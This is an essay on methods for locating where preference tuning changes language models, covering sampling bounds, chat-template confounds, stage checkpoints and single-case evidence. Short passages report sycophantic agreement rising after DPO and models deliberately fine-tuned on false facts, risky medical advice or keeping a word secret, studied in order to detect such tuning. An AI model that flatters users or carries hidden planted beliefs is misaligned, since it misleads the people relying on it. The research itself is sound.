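Let $q$ be the share of all model pairs that have no middle peak. If a researcher samples $n$ pairs independently, the probability that every one of them has a middle peak is $(1-q)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

If the one pair tested has a middle peak, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the share of pairs without one is 95 per cent, so the result is compatible with nearly all pairs lacking one. The bound falls to 63 per cent if three out of three pairs have a middle peak, and to 26 per cent if ten out of ten do. It would take 59 pairs, all with a middle peak, to bring the bound below 5 per cent.

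These figures assume that the researcher samples pairs at random and defines "middle" in advance. In practice, researchers choose models that are public and small enough to run. The definition matters because some peaks will fall in the middle by chance. If "middle" means the central third of the network and peaks are equally likely at any depth, a third of pairs will peak there.

Pairs from the same family or training recipe count for less than their number. If $n$ pairs come from families with $m$ pairs each, and results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of pairs is roughly

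$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} .$$

If pairs in the same family always agree, ten pairs from two families of five provide only as much evidence as two independent pairs, and the upper bound rises from 26 to 78 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the ten pairs are equivalent to about 3.3 independent pairs, and the bound is roughly 59 per cent.

Many published models are related in this way, including three of the four that Saha and colleagues tested. Tülu 3 8B has the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also shares its post-training recipe with OLMo 2, according to the OLMo 2 technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

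Laubrock's work on negated statements shows how a result from one pair of models can mislead. He measured how much of the improvement from post-training he could transfer to the base model by patching only the positions of the statement itself. The share reached 82 per cent at layer 12 in OLMo 2, but at most 45 per cent in Gemma 3 12B, 23 per cent in Apertus and 19 per cent in Gemma 3 4B. The OLMo 2 result alone would have suggested that post-training mainly changed how the model represents the statement. The share differed considerably even between the two Gemma models, which belong to the same family.

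### What separates Llama-3.2-1B from its Instruct version

The two models differ by more than the repeated rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO confirmed in Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*. According to Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), post-training also extended the context length to 128,000 tokens. It used synthetic data and a mixture of examples for summarisation, rewriting, instruction following, reasoning and tool use.

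Any of these steps could produce a peak in a patching curve. Suppose SFT adds 8 to the preference margin at the ninth of 16 layers, and DPO adds 0.25 at every layer. A component patch from Instruct into the base model would give 8.25 at the ninth layer and 0.25 elsewhere, which would look like strong evidence that preference tuning is localised. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints in the same way would give 0.25 at every layer.

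Researchers can't make that comparison with the released Llama models. In the model card, Meta mentions SFT checkpoints as the starting point for compressed versions of the model, but describes the collection as pretrained and instruction-tuned models. Even an SFT checkpoint would not fully separate SFT from DPO, because Meta repeats the two steps in rounds, and SFT in a later round can imitate responses from a model that DPO has already changed.

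The 1B model also has an unusual origin. Meta made it by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the network and adjusting the rest. To recover lost performance, Meta then used distillation, training the pruned model to match the predictions of the larger Llama 3.1 8B and 70B models.

Both steps came before post-training, so the base and Instruct models share them. They therefore don't directly explain a difference between the two models, but they could affect where it appears. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and the 1B model has 16, and Meta did not specify in its announcement which parts it removed. A middle layer in the pruned model may perform computation that was spread across several layers in the original. Researchers could test whether pruning matters by applying the same post-training to a model of similar size trained from scratch.

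### Unfamiliar chat formats

Chat models normally receive text in a template with special tokens that mark conversation turns, and a base model may never have learned what these tokens mean. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports that in the base version of an 8B Nemotron model, the vectors for the two turn markers are exactly zero, because training sets them only at the Instruct stage. They are not zero in the 3B model, so two sizes of the same model can differ.

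If a researcher runs both models on chat-formatted text, patching Instruct's activations into the base model also gives its upper layers information about how to interpret the format. Those layers may then process the text as a finished question that an assistant should answer. This can raise the probability of a polite, direct answer much more than that of an odd one, so the margin grows even if DPO contributed nothing to the patched layer.

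A simple check is to test both models with and without the template. Suppose these are the preference margins:

| Model | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | −3 |
| Instruct | 4 | 5 |

The gap between the models is 8 with the template and 2 without it. Most of the larger gap arises because the template lowers the base model's margin by 5. A patching study that used only prompts with the template could therefore locate the layers that process the format.

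*As a Language Model* (2026) uses this design to study how models refer to themselves, comparing base and Instruct models with and without the template. Laubrock gave both models the same plain prompt in his main comparisons and marked comparisons across formats as confounded. On textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B's ability to distinguish human from AI writing fell from a d′ of 1.64 to 0.68 after post-training, with plain prompts for both versions. The post-trained model scored 0.27 with its chat template, so a comparison across formats would have made the decline look about 40 per cent larger.

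Plain prompts are an imperfect solution because some tuned behaviour may appear only with a chat template. Chaudhury says that both Llama models processed the same input sequences, but he does not mention a chat template in his methods section.

### Checkpoints from each stage

Few model releases include a checkpoint from each stage of post-training. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) calls this shortage an obstacle to research and OLMo a notable exception. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 have checkpoints from SFT, DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. Only the step from SFT to DPO is preference tuning in the sense used here.

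Olmo 3 allows more comparisons. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 checkpoints at the 7B size, all descended from one base model. Three belong to a line trained for explicit reasoning and three to an ordinary Instruct line, each with SFT, DPO and final versions. Another six were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

These releases show that attributing every change to preference tuning can be misleading. In Laubrock's authorship test, OLMo 2's d′ on the textbook summaries fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT, then barely changed, at −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 at the end. On short chat messages, however, the d′ of OLMo 3's Instruct line fell only at the preference stage, from −0.09 to −0.30.

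DPO can also be the main cause of a change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. In one part of the preference data, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Training on this part alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs judged by a GPT model. So even an isolated DPO stage can combine several distinct effects.

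Other behaviours change less predictably. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits that Tülu 3 models had picked up during SFT. The later training stages strengthened some and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

The final training stage can also change a model in a different direction from the earlier ones. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured roughly how many dimensions the representations of Tülu 3.1 8B use. The number fell steadily during the final reinforcement learning stage, in contrast to SFT and DPO. Comparing only the base model with the final release would combine these opposing changes into one number.

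The effect of a training stage also depends on the stages before it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the same final reinforcement learning produced consistently better results when it started from the DPO checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint.

None of the studies described here compares layers across every training stage with one causal method. Laubrock swapped layers between base and SFT checkpoints, but not between SFT and DPO. Saha and colleagues compared OLMo 2's SFT and DPO checkpoints at each layer, but only by measuring differences in activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used probes to follow OLMo 2 7B through all its stages. It found that accuracy changed differently across checkpoints for a probe fitted once and reused than for a probe refitted each time. A fall in a reused probe's accuracy may therefore mean only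 that the information has moved to a different direction.

The SFT and DPO stages use different examples as well as different losses, so even with a checkpoint from each stage, a difference in which layers they affect could come from the data or the objective. Separating the two would require new training runs, for example SFT on only the preferred responses from the DPO dataset.

### Narrowly tuned models leave unusually clear traces

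Researchers often fine-tune a model on one narrow topic so that they know what it should have learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason not to treat such models as stand-ins for ordinary chat models. The study covered 33 of them, built from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others to give risky advice or keep a word secret.

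The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and the model it was trained from on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations across the texts, halfway through the network, and translated the averages into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". Adding the average difference to the model's activations as it generated text made its output resemble the fine-tuning data.

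An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The researchers suspect overfitting. The training examples all share a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. Removing the constant shift made the tuned models worse on their fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift, though in some cases the models then learned the intended lesson less well.

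A constant shift is easy to find with a patch or a single direction because it is present on almost any prompt. A narrowly tuned model could therefore make the effects of fine-tuning look simpler than they are with a broad preference dataset, where one example rewards a refusal and the next a detailed answer. The researchers chose the middle layer in advance because they expected the richest representations there, so the study does not show that narrow tuning acts in the middle of the network.

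This caution applies to the Qwen model trained to give bad medical advice and, to a lesser degree, to the GPT-2 model trained to write negative film reviews. Both are useful for testing methods, but their depth profiles are weak evidence about general preference tuning.

### What a single case can establish

The sampling argument limits claims about how common a pattern is, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every model. Zhang and Dong achieved nearly the full reduction in DPO loss in Llama-3.1-8B with adapters in only a third of its layers, so lowering the loss does not always require changes throughout the network.

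A single case can also prove that something is possible. Prakash and colleagues needed only one family of tuned models to show that an untuned model can use activations from a tuned version of itself.

More prompts help when a claim is about what happened in one particular pair of models, but controls matter more. A counterexample to a claim about preference tuning must come from checkpoints that differ only in preference tuning, tested on text that both models can process properly. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether the result comes from the training recipe or from one run, although the repeats would still share a base model.

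One case can also supply a precise hypothesis to test. From Chaudhury's result, a researcher could predict that patching components from the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B into its SFT checkpoint will have the largest effect near the eighteenth of the model's 32 layers, which corresponds to layer 8 in his model. OLMo 2 7B also has 32 layers but was pretrained separately, so it could provide a second test.
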